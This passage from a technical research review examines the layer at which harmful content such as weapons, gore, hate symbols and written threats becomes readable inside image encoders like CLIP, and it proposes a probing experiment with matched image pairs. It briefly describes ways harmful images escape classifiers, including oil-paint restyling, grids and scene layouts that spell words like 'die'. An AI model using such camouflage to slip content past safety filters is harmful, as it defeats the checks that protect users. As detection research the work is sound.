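A convincing onset claim also needs baselines that use the same labels but not the trained encoder's features. At minimum, these should include pixel statistics and file properties such as size and format. When the probe reads the language backbone, replacing the image with a grey canvas shows how well the request alone predicts the label. Researchers can also compare the trained encoder with one that has random weights, since its layers also mix information between patches. If both curves rise in a similar way, the rise has little to do with learning about harm. Researchers should fix the onset rule, including the number of consecutive layers, before looking at the curves, and report the result with an interval from resampled images.

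None of these controls can show that the model relies on what the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this by splitting a language model's hidden states into many separate features and ranking them twice, by their importance to a probe and by their influence on the model's behaviour. When the top 32 to 1,024 features in each ranking were compared, only 5 to 126 appeared in both. The paper then separately removes the shared features and those important only to the probe, and compares how often each removal changes the behaviour. An equivalent test for an image encoder would remove the features a harm probe uses at its onset layer and check whether the model still refuses.

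## What each depth of an image encoder makes readable

Few researchers have measured harmful content layer by layer inside an image encoder, but many have measured colours, textures, objects and scenes this way. Their results suggest where the parts of a harmful picture, such as a knife or a burning building, are likely to become readable. The early experiments used convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition before vision transformers. Each unit in the first layer of these networks receives input from only a small area of the picture, and units in later layers receive input from larger areas.

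### Copying layers to a new task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how deep into a network the layers remain useful for a different task. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two groups of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights on group B. If the resulting network, AnB, classifies group B as well as network B does, its first n layers are general.

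If it does worse, the copied layers may be too specialised for group A, but there is another possible reason. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and newly trained upper layers may be unable to recover that arrangement. To measure this effect, the researchers also copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the rest on group B. Specialisation cannot hurt this control network, BnB, because the task has not changed. The total loss therefore splits into two parts:

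loss from broken co-adaptation = accuracy(B) − accuracy(BnB)

loss from specialisation = accuracy(BnB) − accuracy(AnB)

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Their units respond to simple patterns, such as edges at a particular angle or patches of colour, which help with nearly any picture. When the copy extended to layers 3, 4 or 5, most of the drop in performance came from broken co-adaptation, meaning that the copy separated units that had learned to work together. At layers 6 and 7, the control network had almost recovered, and most of the drop came from the features' specialisation to their original task. Layers also transferred less well when one group contained only man-made objects and the other only natural ones.

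Detecting harm is a new task for an encoder trained without harm labels, so its last layers may suit the task less well than earlier ones. However, the experiment does not identify the layer at which harm first becomes readable, because the hybrid networks had at least one newly trained layer, and usually several, above the copied ones. These new layers could extract much information that a linear probe on layer 2 could not.

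### Probes and single units in convolutional networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured linear readability directly. They took ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 16 residual blocks, and trained a separate linear classifier after each block to name the ImageNet class of a photograph. The share of wrong answers on held-out photographs fell as follows:

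| Residual block | Input | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 99% | 94% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point, and more than half of the improvement came in the last six blocks. But these labels were the classes ResNet-50 was trained to distinguish, so its last layer had to make them linearly separable. A concept outside the training objective need not be linearly separable there, and may be most readable at an earlier layer.

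Some of the rise can also occur without learning. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights lowered the probe error from 8% to 2%. A harm probe therefore needs the random-weight baseline described earlier.

Probes show that a class has become readable, but not which simpler features it rests on. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for those by examining individual units. They used pictures in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each unit, they kept the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared that area M with the area L that annotators had marked for a concept:

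overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but the ranking of networks stayed the same when the researchers varied it. In AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth.

Counting detectors can understate what a layer makes readable. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the fifth layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but the layer contained the same information, and a linear classifier could still separate the same classes. A probe may therefore be able to detect weapons in the activations of an encoder that has no "weapon" unit.

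### From colours to objects in vision transformers

The early layers of a vision transformer mostly stick to local patterns, although nothing in the design forces them to. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four 12-layer transformers. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it most and used CLIP to pick the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. They analysed only the neurons whose label fitted better than the layer's average, a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer.

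Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants had a small share at first and dominated the late layers. The number of distinct labels roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in the early layers, partly because many early neurons shared a label. In the first layer of one model, for example, 19 neurons were labelled "green".

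Places and activities are especially relevant to harm because violence is often an activity in a setting. Places and buildings kept a fairly stable share of the labelled neurons across the layers of most models, so this method doesn't show a clear layer where scenes first become readable. Activities such as fishing or cooking accounted for about a quarter of the labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers, far more than in the other models. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from CLIP's training on captions, which often describe what people are doing.

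Colour can remain readable in late layers even if few neurons there are labelled for it, because a label records only what activates a neuron most strongly, while a probe can combine weak traces from hundreds of neurons. In a small exploratory test on CLIP, linear probes could detect "green" at every layer but "sphere" only in later ones. The test covered only fruit and vegetables, with 336 test photographs, and the late appearance of "sphere" may be an artefact of the labelling.

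Spatial layout becomes readable in later layers than texture. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) finds edges and textures in layers 0 to 3 of a transformer trained to distinguish 21,000 classes, while a linear probe can read how far away things are by layers 5 to 8. Estimating distance requires comparing sizes and overlaps across the whole picture, so the patches must first exchange information. Some of this spatial detail disappears after layer 8. A non-linear probe with 257 times as many parameters had a slightly larger error than the linear one (0.0920 against 0.0875), so the linear probe did not miss distance information that the larger probe could read.

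Unlike all these properties, "dangerous" is something people associate with the object in the picture, not a visible quality like green or round. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, studied a harmless association of this kind, the typical colour of an object. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, turned them grey and trained probes to predict each object's usual colour. The photographs of each kind of object were either all in the training data or all in the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow. It had to rely on something that grey photographs of bananas share with those of other yellow things.

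Using the best layer of the base-size DINOv2 encoder, the probe named the right colour for 43.8% of the unseen objects, compared with 14.0% for always guessing the most common colour and 77.0% for the probe on images with their original colours. The researchers also took pictures of objects in false colours, such as a blue strawberry, and turned them grey. Probes could still predict the typical colour but had almost no success with the false one, so the signal did not come from traces of the original pixels.

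The depth curves for typical colour and object identity were similar but not identical. In all five transformers tested, object recognition improved with depth. Prediction of typical colour generally improved up to the middle layers, then fell somewhat at the end in several models, most clearly in one trained to reconstruct missing patches. Because the two curves diverged within the same network, their shape seems to depend at least as much on what the probe has to predict as on whether the network is convolutional or a transformer.

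Visual cues become easier to read after some processing, whether or not the model has a separate encoder. According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), probes identified various visual cues with 13–32% accuracy just before the first encoder layer and did best late in the encoder or early in the language backbone. In Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate encoder, probe accuracy started at 14–30% and peaked around layer 9 of the language model. If harmful content follows this pattern, a monitor for a model without an encoder would have to read the language model's layers.

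### The summary token and the patch tokens

All these depths also depend on which token the probe reads. CLIP's summary (CLS) token has to collect its content from the patches. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, observed this in a 12-layer CLIP by splitting each token's hidden state into features and counting the active ones. Patch tokens typically had 300 to 700 active features, with more near the centre of the picture. The summary token had few at first and became much richer in features around layers 6 and 7.

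The difference in the number of active features suggests that harm will become readable later in the summary token than in the patches that show it, though this number does not measure how well a probe can read any particular concept. A researcher who probes only the summary token might conclude that harm first becomes readable in the middle of the encoder when the patches contain the same information several layers earlier.

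A patch token does not always keep representing its own part of the picture. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a contrastively trained encoder with 50 layers. Up to layer 32, each patch drew mainly on its surroundings. At layer 33, several background patches abruptly became "global tokens", from which all the other patches drew information. If a probe detects harmful content at such a patch, the harmful object may be elsewhere in the picture. A layer before this change may therefore be better for locating a small weapon, even if a later layer is better for recognising that the picture contains one.

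### How training moves the best layer

Bolya and colleagues also tested which encoder layer's frozen output works best as input to a newly trained component. For their own encoder, the best layer varied widely by task. Tracking objects through a video worked best from layer 32, estimating distance from layer 39, outlining objects from layer 44, and answering questions about images from layer 47. The last layer did poorly on several tasks that an earlier layer handled well.

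A comparison with other encoders shows the influence of training. Contrastive training matches images with texts, captioning trains the encoder together with a model that writes descriptions, and self-supervised training uses images alone. SigLIP 2 combines several objectives. The numbers in the middle columns are the best layers:

| Encoder | Training | Layers | Tracking | Distance | Outlines | Tracking score, best and last layer |
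|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | Contrastive | 24 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 39.4 and 37.1 |
| Perception Encoder G | Contrastive | 50 | 32 | 39 | 44 | 56.8 and 42.8 |
| AIMv2-3B | Captioning | 24 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 54.7 and 29.3 |
| SigLIP 2-so | Mixed | 27 | 15 | 25 | 24 | 51.4 and 45.3 |
| DINOv2-L | Self-supervised | 24 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 58.7 and 58.2 |

DINOv2 learns detailed correspondences between parts of images, and its large version keeps them until almost the last layer. The contrastive and captioning encoders must produce output that matches or predicts text, and their last layers lose some spatial detail in the process. Bolya and colleagues describe the layers from 33 on as a decoder that assembles global information. Less is lost on tasks closer to what the encoder was trained for.

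How much the choice of layer matters depends on the encoder. In CLIP-L, layer 17 is best for tracking, but the last layer scores only 2.3 points lower. AIMv2 loses almost half its score between layer 13 and the last layer. Finding the exact peak may therefore do little to improve a harm filter on CLIP, but it could matter a great deal for another encoder.

Reading text follows a different pattern across layers, which matters for harmful writing in images. When Bolya and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model with 3 billion parameters, the combined model scored 65.5 on questions about documents and charts with features from layer 41, 65.9 with layer 47 and 56.6 with layer 50. Captioning was slightly better with the last layer. The final three layers therefore lost information needed for reading text but kept what captioning needs.

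In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues also found that reading text required deep layers when the encoder was CLIP. They trained LLaVA-style models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on features from different depths and tested them on ten datasets. Shallow and middle layers were much better for counting and locating objects. Combining features from shallow, middle and deep layers improved results on nine of the ten datasets. *Multi-Layer Visual Feature Fusion in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that performance was best when the layers combined came from groups with clearly different representations. A harm detector that has to recognise a slogan, count weapons and determine where they point may therefore do better with several layers than with any single one.

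The training objective can determine whether text is readable at any depth. In tests by Bolya and colleagues, DINOv2-g answered 14.7% of questions about scanned documents correctly with its best layer connected to an 8-billion-parameter language model. CLIP answered 49.5% correctly, although it is a smaller encoder and supplied fewer visual tokens. DINOv2 never saw captions, so its training did less to teach it what written words mean. Such an encoder may capture the shapes of the writing in a threatening note but little of its meaning.

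Further training can move an encoder's best features from an inner layer to its last layer. Bolya and colleagues removed the last three layers of their encoder, connected the rest to a language model and trained the whole system on 70 million examples. Afterwards, the encoder's new last layer was the best one for every group of language tasks, including finding a described object in a picture, even though the additional training data contained no examples of that task.

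In some other vision-language models, joint training made information harder to read from the encoder. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva compared three encoders before and after such training. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, both built on CLIP, typical colour became somewhat harder to read and object identity much harder. Both became readable again later in the model, which suggests that training had changed the format of the information instead of deleting it. PaliGemma's encoder hardly changed. Onset layers measured on public CLIP weights may therefore not hold for models that train CLIP further, and a falling probe score does not prove that a model has lost the concept.

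### Features that steer CLIP

None of the probe results show that the encoder uses what a probe can read. Sparse autoencoders make it possible to test this for individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + fₖnₖ

Each n is a fixed direction, each f measures how active that direction's feature is for the given token, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction in which most of the f values are zero. Ideally, each direction will represent one recognisable thing, such as blond hair, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

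Joseph and colleagues trained such autoencoders on every layer of the 12-layer CLIP. To test a feature, they set it to a high value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto n words scores about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to a feature that affects about ten words. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features and a similar share of ordinary neurons passed. But there are many more features than neurons, so a sample of features from the last layer could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a sample of neurons.

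These results show that CLIP's output can respond to a feature, but the test sets the feature to an extreme value that may never occur with a real picture. Suppressing features on real photographs is closer to normal operation. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features for blond hair that interfered with classifying gender, and features for land or water backgrounds that interfered with classifying birds. They conclude that suppression works best in the middle layers, but their figures are less uniform. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, hair colour was easiest to isolate at layers 7 and 8, and backgrounds at layer 2. When they tolerated small losses for other groups of pictures, the best layers were 9 for hair colour and 5 for backgrounds.

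The differences between layers are also small. For the hair task, accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 77.78% with the unmodified model to 81.11% at layers 7 and 8, and to 80.56% at layer 11, the last layer. These figures fit a group of 180 photographs, in which case the best layers classified six more photographs correctly than the unmodified model and one more than the last layer. The evidence that backgrounds separate earlier than hair is more interesting. Joseph and colleagues suspect that diffuse features become entangled with others as depth increases, but with only two tasks, this remains a guess.

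A third experiment studied text inside images. Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Suppressing 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer raised accuracy on one set of such photographs from 54% to 79% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. CLIP's last layer therefore contains features for written words that affect its output. Harmful words are plausibly detectable there too, although recognising the word "tiger" is much easier than understanding a threat.

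Autoencoder features are an unreliable list of what an encoder represents. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 22 of the 24-layer CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. It had a feature for 96.3% of the concepts in the collection used for Network Dissection, but lacked one for 27–45% of the concepts in two larger sets related to ImageNet. CLIP may therefore still represent grenades even if the autoencoder has no "grenade" feature.

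Whether a feature has a clear meaning also barely predicts whether it influences the answer. Kulkarni and colleagues activated each feature while LLaVA looked at a blank white image, then compared the model's one-word answer with the feature's label. About 39% of features had above-average interpretability, 44% had above-average steerability, and 19% had both, close to the 17% expected if the two properties were unrelated. A feature that responds clearly to weapons could therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

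An encoder can also be built with interpretable features from the start. In *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026), the image vector has 55,296 non-negative entries, of which fewer than 1% are active on average. The model classified images slightly better than an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data (75.6% against 75.1% on average) but was worse at matching photographs with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that it focuses on the main subject of a picture. If so, it would be a poor choice for finding a small hate symbol in a crowd.

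### A prediction for harmful content

None of these experiments used harmful pictures, so applying their results to harm is a prediction. This prediction assumes that roughly the same information becomes readable at the same fraction of the depth in encoders with 12, 24 or 50 layers.

In a CLIP encoder like LLaVA-1.5's, crude cues should be readable from the first layers on. A probe for gore or nudity will have some success there by using red areas and skin tones, but it will confuse blood with ketchup. Weapons and other objects should become much easier to recognise through the middle of the encoder and be most readable in roughly its last third. Written threats should also require deep layers, though the last layer may not be the best one for detecting them.

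Harm that depends on a combination of things can become readable as soon as those things do, because a linear probe can add up the evidence for each, such as "knife" and "blood". But that evidence doesn't distinguish a cook cutting meat beside a colleague from an attacker threatening someone with a knife. Both pictures contain two people, a knife and blood, so the probe also needs a feature for the action or for how the people and the knife relate. CLIP has many late neurons for activities, which suggests that such features appear towards the end of the encoder. Context that depends on the user's request cannot appear in the encoder.

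The results for typical colour also suggest that probes will only partly succeed on new kinds of harm. Probes predicted the typical colours of objects they weren't trained on far better than chance, but were wrong more often than right. So a probe trained on guns and knives may miss many grenades, even at its best layer.

A good test would compare pictures that contain the same objects and differ only in the action, such as cooking and assault with the same kind of knife. The prediction would be wrong if a probe in the first quarter of the encoder could separate these in photographs from new sources, with accuracy well above the pixel baseline.

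## Evidence on harmful content inside the image encoder

Almost all direct evidence on harmful pictures comes from the encoder's final output. CLIP turns each picture into a single vector, called an embedding, and many developers have trained harm classifiers on that vector while keeping the encoder frozen. If such a classifier works, harmful content is readable after the last layer. It may also be readable much earlier, but testing only the output cannot show this.

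### Classifiers built on CLIP embeddings

In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built a classifier called Q16 to find offensive or disturbing pictures in large datasets. Their training data came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. They counted the 962 pictures with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate, used the 712 with a rating above 3.5 as counterexamples, and left out the rest.

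CLIP can make a rough judgement without any training. A researcher compares the picture's embedding x with the embeddings of two sentences, such as "This image is about something negative" and the same sentence with "positive", and picks the closer one. Schramowski and colleagues started from two sentence embeddings of this kind and adjusted them by gradient descent. The result is a linear classifier:

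log [p(negative) / p(positive)] = x · (z(negative) − z(positive))

Here z stands for the two adjusted sentence embeddings, and all vectors have length 1. On pictures not used in training, Q16 was 96.3% accurate, compared with 57.5% for always guessing "inappropriate". Training on only 60 pictures was enough to exceed 90% accuracy.

How easily harmful content can be read from an image encoder depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. Schramowski and colleagues applied a linear classifier to three versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50. It reached 78.4% on a version trained on ImageNet, 82.1% on a version trained on a larger ImageNet collection, and 90.6% on CLIP's version. CLIP's training on web pictures and their captions therefore made moral distinctions easier to read, although nobody labelled those pictures as harmful.

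Q16 would score lower than 96.3% on ordinary pictures, because the researchers had removed the 43% of pictures with middling ratings. Q16 also detects more than harmful content. A stricter version flagged 40,501 pictures, about 3% of those in ImageNet. They included pictures of swastikas, a bathtub stained with blood and a person being murdered with a screwdriver, but also 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders.

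LAION, which collects web pictures for training AI, uses a narrower classifier to find sexual content in its datasets. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a linear probe on CLIP embeddings, trained on part of the LAION-400M collection. The paper compares it with Q16 and six other classifiers on 10,146 pictures in 11 categories. The researchers found the pictures by searching for 158 keywords in LAION-5B, a collection of web pictures, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures, with only moderate agreement (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

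Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed harmful pictures with false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The table lists some results for classifiers that use CLIP. MultiHeaded is a set of linear probes, and the Stable Diffusion filter checks the output of that image generator.

| Classifier | Training pictures | Category | F1, web pictures | F1, AI-generated |
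|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION classifier | Web | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Not stated | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | Photo database | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Photo database | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16 | Photo database | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |

On sexual content, the LAION classifier scored about 0.10 lower on generated images than on web images, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, scored about 0.12 higher. This suggests that the classifiers depend on the style of their training images. Generated images are not always harder to classify, however, since Q16 did much better on shocking images when they were generated than when they came from the web.

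F1 also depends on the share of test pictures that are harmful, so comparing F1 between categories or sources can mislead. In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful pictures and flagged 16.6% of harmless ones. If half the pictures were hateful, these error rates would give an F1 of about 0.75. The actual F1 across the whole category was 0.533, which implies that only about 15% of its pictures were hateful. The low score is therefore weak evidence that hate is harder to read from CLIP than nudity.

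A smaller test by Qu and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the content the same. They took 17 photographs that the classifiers had correctly flagged as sexual or violent and made 153 variants by repainting them as oil paintings or arranging smaller pictures in grids. The classifiers generally detected fewer variants as the painting effect got stronger and the grids got larger. In a four-by-four grid, each small picture covers only a sixteenth of the encoder's patches, so some detail may be lost before the classifier receives the embedding. That can't explain the missed oil paintings, which weren't shrunk to fit a grid.

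Qu and colleagues also trained their own linear probes on CLIP embeddings, one for each of the 11 categories. On held-out UnsafeBench pictures, these reached an F1 of 0.859, slightly above a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on the same data (0.844) and well above GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that had no such training (0.717). On other datasets, the probes often did worse:

| Method | UnsafeBench | SMID | Violent behaviour |
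|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.740 |
| Learned prompts with CLIP | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.921 |

The second method learns text prompts for CLIP, much as Q16 does. It did worse on UnsafeBench but far better on the two other datasets. CLIP's output therefore contained information about violence that the linear probes had not learned to use. When a harm probe fails on pictures from a new source, the cause may be its training data rather than the encoder.

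None of these classifiers identifies the layers that put harmful content into the embedding. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, come closer by analysing CLIP's weights without using any pictures. An attention head multiplies the vectors it receives by a matrix W, which they split into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The head writes direction v into its output in proportion to how much of direction u is in its input, with strength σ. The researchers described each direction v with a few phrases from a large list. One direction in the last layer, for example, matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Weakening selected directions made CLIP less sensitive to unsafe content, so some of that content passes through the heads they changed. But they analysed only the last four of the 24 layers, so they didn't determine how much the first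 20 had already made readable.

### What is known about each kind of harm

The case for harmful content being readable in early layers is strongest for nudity and blood, because of their colours, but a classifier that uses only pixel statistics can also use those colours. No study has measured the layer at which a probe can distinguish a nude body from a body in skin-coloured clothes, or blood from paint.

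*VisualScratchpad* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to six of the 24 layers of the large CLIP encoder and found features for objects in the middle layers. Its case studies used layer 18, counting from 0, because the features there matched objects especially well. Since weapons are objects, this fits the earlier prediction for them. More direct evidence would be easy to get. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50 to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include "revolver" and "guillotine", but published only average error rates. The error rates for these two classes would give a first depth curve for weapons without any new pictures.

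Violence is usually a relation between people, so it may become readable only in the later layers of the image encoder. Dorszewski and colleagues found neurons for activities in CLIP's late layers, and *VisualScratchpad* found features for whole scenes in deep layers, but neither study used violent pictures. A probe could also score well in earlier layers by detecting things that often accompany violence, such as fire, uniforms or crowds.

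The shape of a hate symbol may become readable at a different depth from its meaning. A probe trained on swastikas needs only to recognise a simple figure. To flag a symbol that was not in its training data, a probe needs an encoder that represents what hate symbols have in common, which is their history and use. CLIP could have learned some of this from captions. There are no measurements by depth, and the evidence at the output is mixed. Q16 found several Nazi symbols in ImageNet, but Qu and colleagues counted 58 pictures with hateful content, including tattooed swastikas, that both Q16 and GPT-4V missed.

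The evidence is best for harmful text in images, because researchers have studied how printed words mislead CLIP. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the name of a wrong object at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained two probes on the summary (CLS) token after every layer of CLIP encoders of several sizes, one to name the object and the other to name the printed word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually, while accuracy for words stayed low at first, rose steeply in the second half of the layers and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model.

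Hufe and colleagues also traced how words reach the summary token. In a 12-layer CLIP, a few attention heads, all in the second half of the network, concentrated on patches with printed text. Accuracy for words rose sharply only after these heads. Reducing how much the summary token drew on patches through such heads weakened the printed word's influence on CLIP's classification. Because the heads take the information from the patches, a probe on the right patches might read the word before it reaches the summary token. The late onset therefore applies to the summary token, which LLaVA-1.5 does not use.

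Recognising one of 100 familiar words is also much easier than understanding a threat. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in the last fifth of CLIP's layers and found separate heads for objects and for text. One text feature responded to both "Tamron" and "Tabor", which look alike but have unrelated meanings. Such features would help a probe recognise the shape of a word, but the probe could confuse a threat with a harmless word that has similar letters.

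A model can fail even to read the letters if its early layers lose the letters' overall shape. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created pictures in which the arrangement of a scene spells a word, such as people and picnic things on a beach forming "die". People who had been told to look for a word recognised it in about 96% of such pictures, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised it in 0.5%. Training only the image encoder on 1,500 examples raised the model's rate to 89.3%.

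Training only the early part of the encoder worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training only the middle or late part. A change in the early layers alters everything the later layers receive, so the early layers may only need to preserve the outlines from which later ones recognise the harmful word. The result therefore doesn't show that harmful words become readable in the early layers. A linear probe after each layer, before and after training, would distinguish between these explanations.

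### Hateful memes

A meme can be hateful even though neither its picture nor its caption is hateful on its own. In an invented example, the caption "Send them back" is hateful over a photograph of refugees but harmless over a box of shoes in the wrong size. The photograph of the refugees is harmless with the caption "Volunteers needed on Saturday". The Hateful Memes dataset, which Kiela and colleagues released in 2020, contains many variants of hateful memes made harmless by replacing only the picture or only the caption.

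A classifier that receives only the photograph must fail on part of this dataset. In the example, it can rank the hateful meme above the one with the shoes, but it must give the two memes with refugees the same score. Its AUROC on these three memes is therefore at most (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A classifier that receives only the caption has the same limit.

Adding a score for the picture to a score for the caption would solve this example, but not all memes. Consider two captions and two photographs:

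| Photograph | "Send them back" | "They deserve a hero's welcome" |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees | Hateful | Harmless |
| Neo-Nazi marchers | Harmless | Hateful |

This is the XOR pattern. No sum of a picture score and a caption score can rank both hateful memes above both harmless ones, so the classifier has to use the combination of picture and caption.

*GatedCLIP* (2026) reports that a baseline that averages CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption had an AUROC of 0.49 on the dataset's validation memes. Combining the embeddings with a learned gate raised it to 0.66. But averaging can still rank many memes correctly, so the chance-level result probably also reflects a weak baseline.

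Older systems had already done much better with the same kind of embeddings. Kumar and Nandakumar's Hate-CLIPper (2022) multiplies the entries of the picture's vector by those of the caption's vector, so a classifier can give each combination its own weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.858. Retrieval-guided contrastive learning later raised this to 0.870 by moving the embeddings of memes with the same label closer together and separating those of similar-looking memes with different labels. CLIP's outputs thus contain much of the information needed, but combining it takes further computation.

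More recent work goes beyond classifiers on embeddings. *ExPO-HM* (2025) trains a model to explain a meme before classifying it, and *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) also aims to combine detection with explanations. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) argues that hateful memes presuppose a context and express false claims, and its detector uses external knowledge to check them. That kind of judgement is unlikely to happen inside an image encoder.

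However, the encoder does receive the caption when it is printed on the picture. If it can recognize the words, it could combine them with the photograph before the language model runs. No one seems to have tested whether this happens, or at which layer.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained probes for harmful content on every layer of an image encoder, using matched safe and unsafe pictures and a pixel baseline. The closest work, by Bachu and colleagues, varied which encoder layer feeds the language model, but it paired harmless pictures with harmful requests and scored the model's answers.

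A first step that needs little compute would be to run the UnsafeBench pictures through a 24-layer CLIP encoder and train a probe for each of the 11 categories at every layer, 264 probes in all. This would show whether probe accuracy changes across layers in different ways for different harms. It could not establish the layer at which any harm first becomes readable, because the safe and unsafe pictures also differ in subject, style and composition.

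For that, each unsafe picture needs a safe partner that shares as much as possible with it:

| Harm | Unsafe picture | Safe partner |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | A nude figure | The same figure in skin-coloured clothes |
| Gore | Blood around a wound | Red paint in the same place |
| Weapon | A hand holding a pistol | The same hand holding a drill |
| Violence | One person attacking another with a knife | The same person handing over the knife |
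| Hate symbol | A flag with a swastika | The flag with an invented sign made of the same strokes |
| Written threat | A note reading "I will hurt you, not help you" | A note reading "I will help you, not hurt you" |

The two notes contain the same words, including "hurt", so a probe can separate them only by using information about word order.

If researchers make the unsafe pictures by editing the safe ones, a probe can learn to detect the editing. They should therefore make both pictures in each pair by editing a third. They should also test every probe on unedited photographs from other sources, since the UnsafeBench results suggest that a probe trained on generated pictures may learn their style.

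The main measure would be the percentage of pairs in which the probe scores the unsafe picture higher, with chance at 50%. With 500 test pairs per category, a result of 75% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Both pictures in a pair must be in the same set, either training or test. Some kinds of weapon and some hate symbols should appear only in the test set, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment on typical colours. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by memorising the shape of a pistol.

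*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that five linear directions could capture how vision-language models represent the safety of text, but images required at least 50. This result is for complete vision-language models, not the image encoder alone, but it suggests that a single probe for "harm" could miss some kinds of harm altogether and that each kind may need its own probe.

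The probes should read the summary token, the average of the patches and individual patches. They should be tested on DINOv2, which learned without captions, as well as on CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from them. If weapons had similar curves in all three encoders but unfamiliar hate symbols were readable only in CLIP and SigLIP 2, this would suggest that those two learned the symbols' meaning from captions. A copy of each encoder with random weights would provide a second baseline alongside the pixel statistics.

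One possible onset rule is to require the probe to beat both baselines by 10 percentage points over several consecutive layers. To find out how often chance alone would satisfy the rule, they could randomly swap the two labels within each pair and train the probes again. The possible results would then have fairly clear interpretations:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Probes on patches pass in the first quarter of the layers, including on new objects and new sources | Early onset |
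| All probes stay near the baselines until the last third | Late onset |
| Probes on patches pass early, but the summary token passes late | The patches hold the information before the summary token collects it |
| Probes pass on edited pairs but not on photographs from new sources | The probes probably rely on traces of how the pairs were made |
| No probe passes at any layer | These probes cannot read the harm from this encoder |

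Training probes for ordinary objects on the same pictures would also help. If a probe could first distinguish a drill from a pistol at layer 12, but a "safe or unsafe" probe worked on unfamiliar weapons only from layer 18, the object would be readable earlier in the encoder than the danger associated with it.

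## What the projector passes on to the language model

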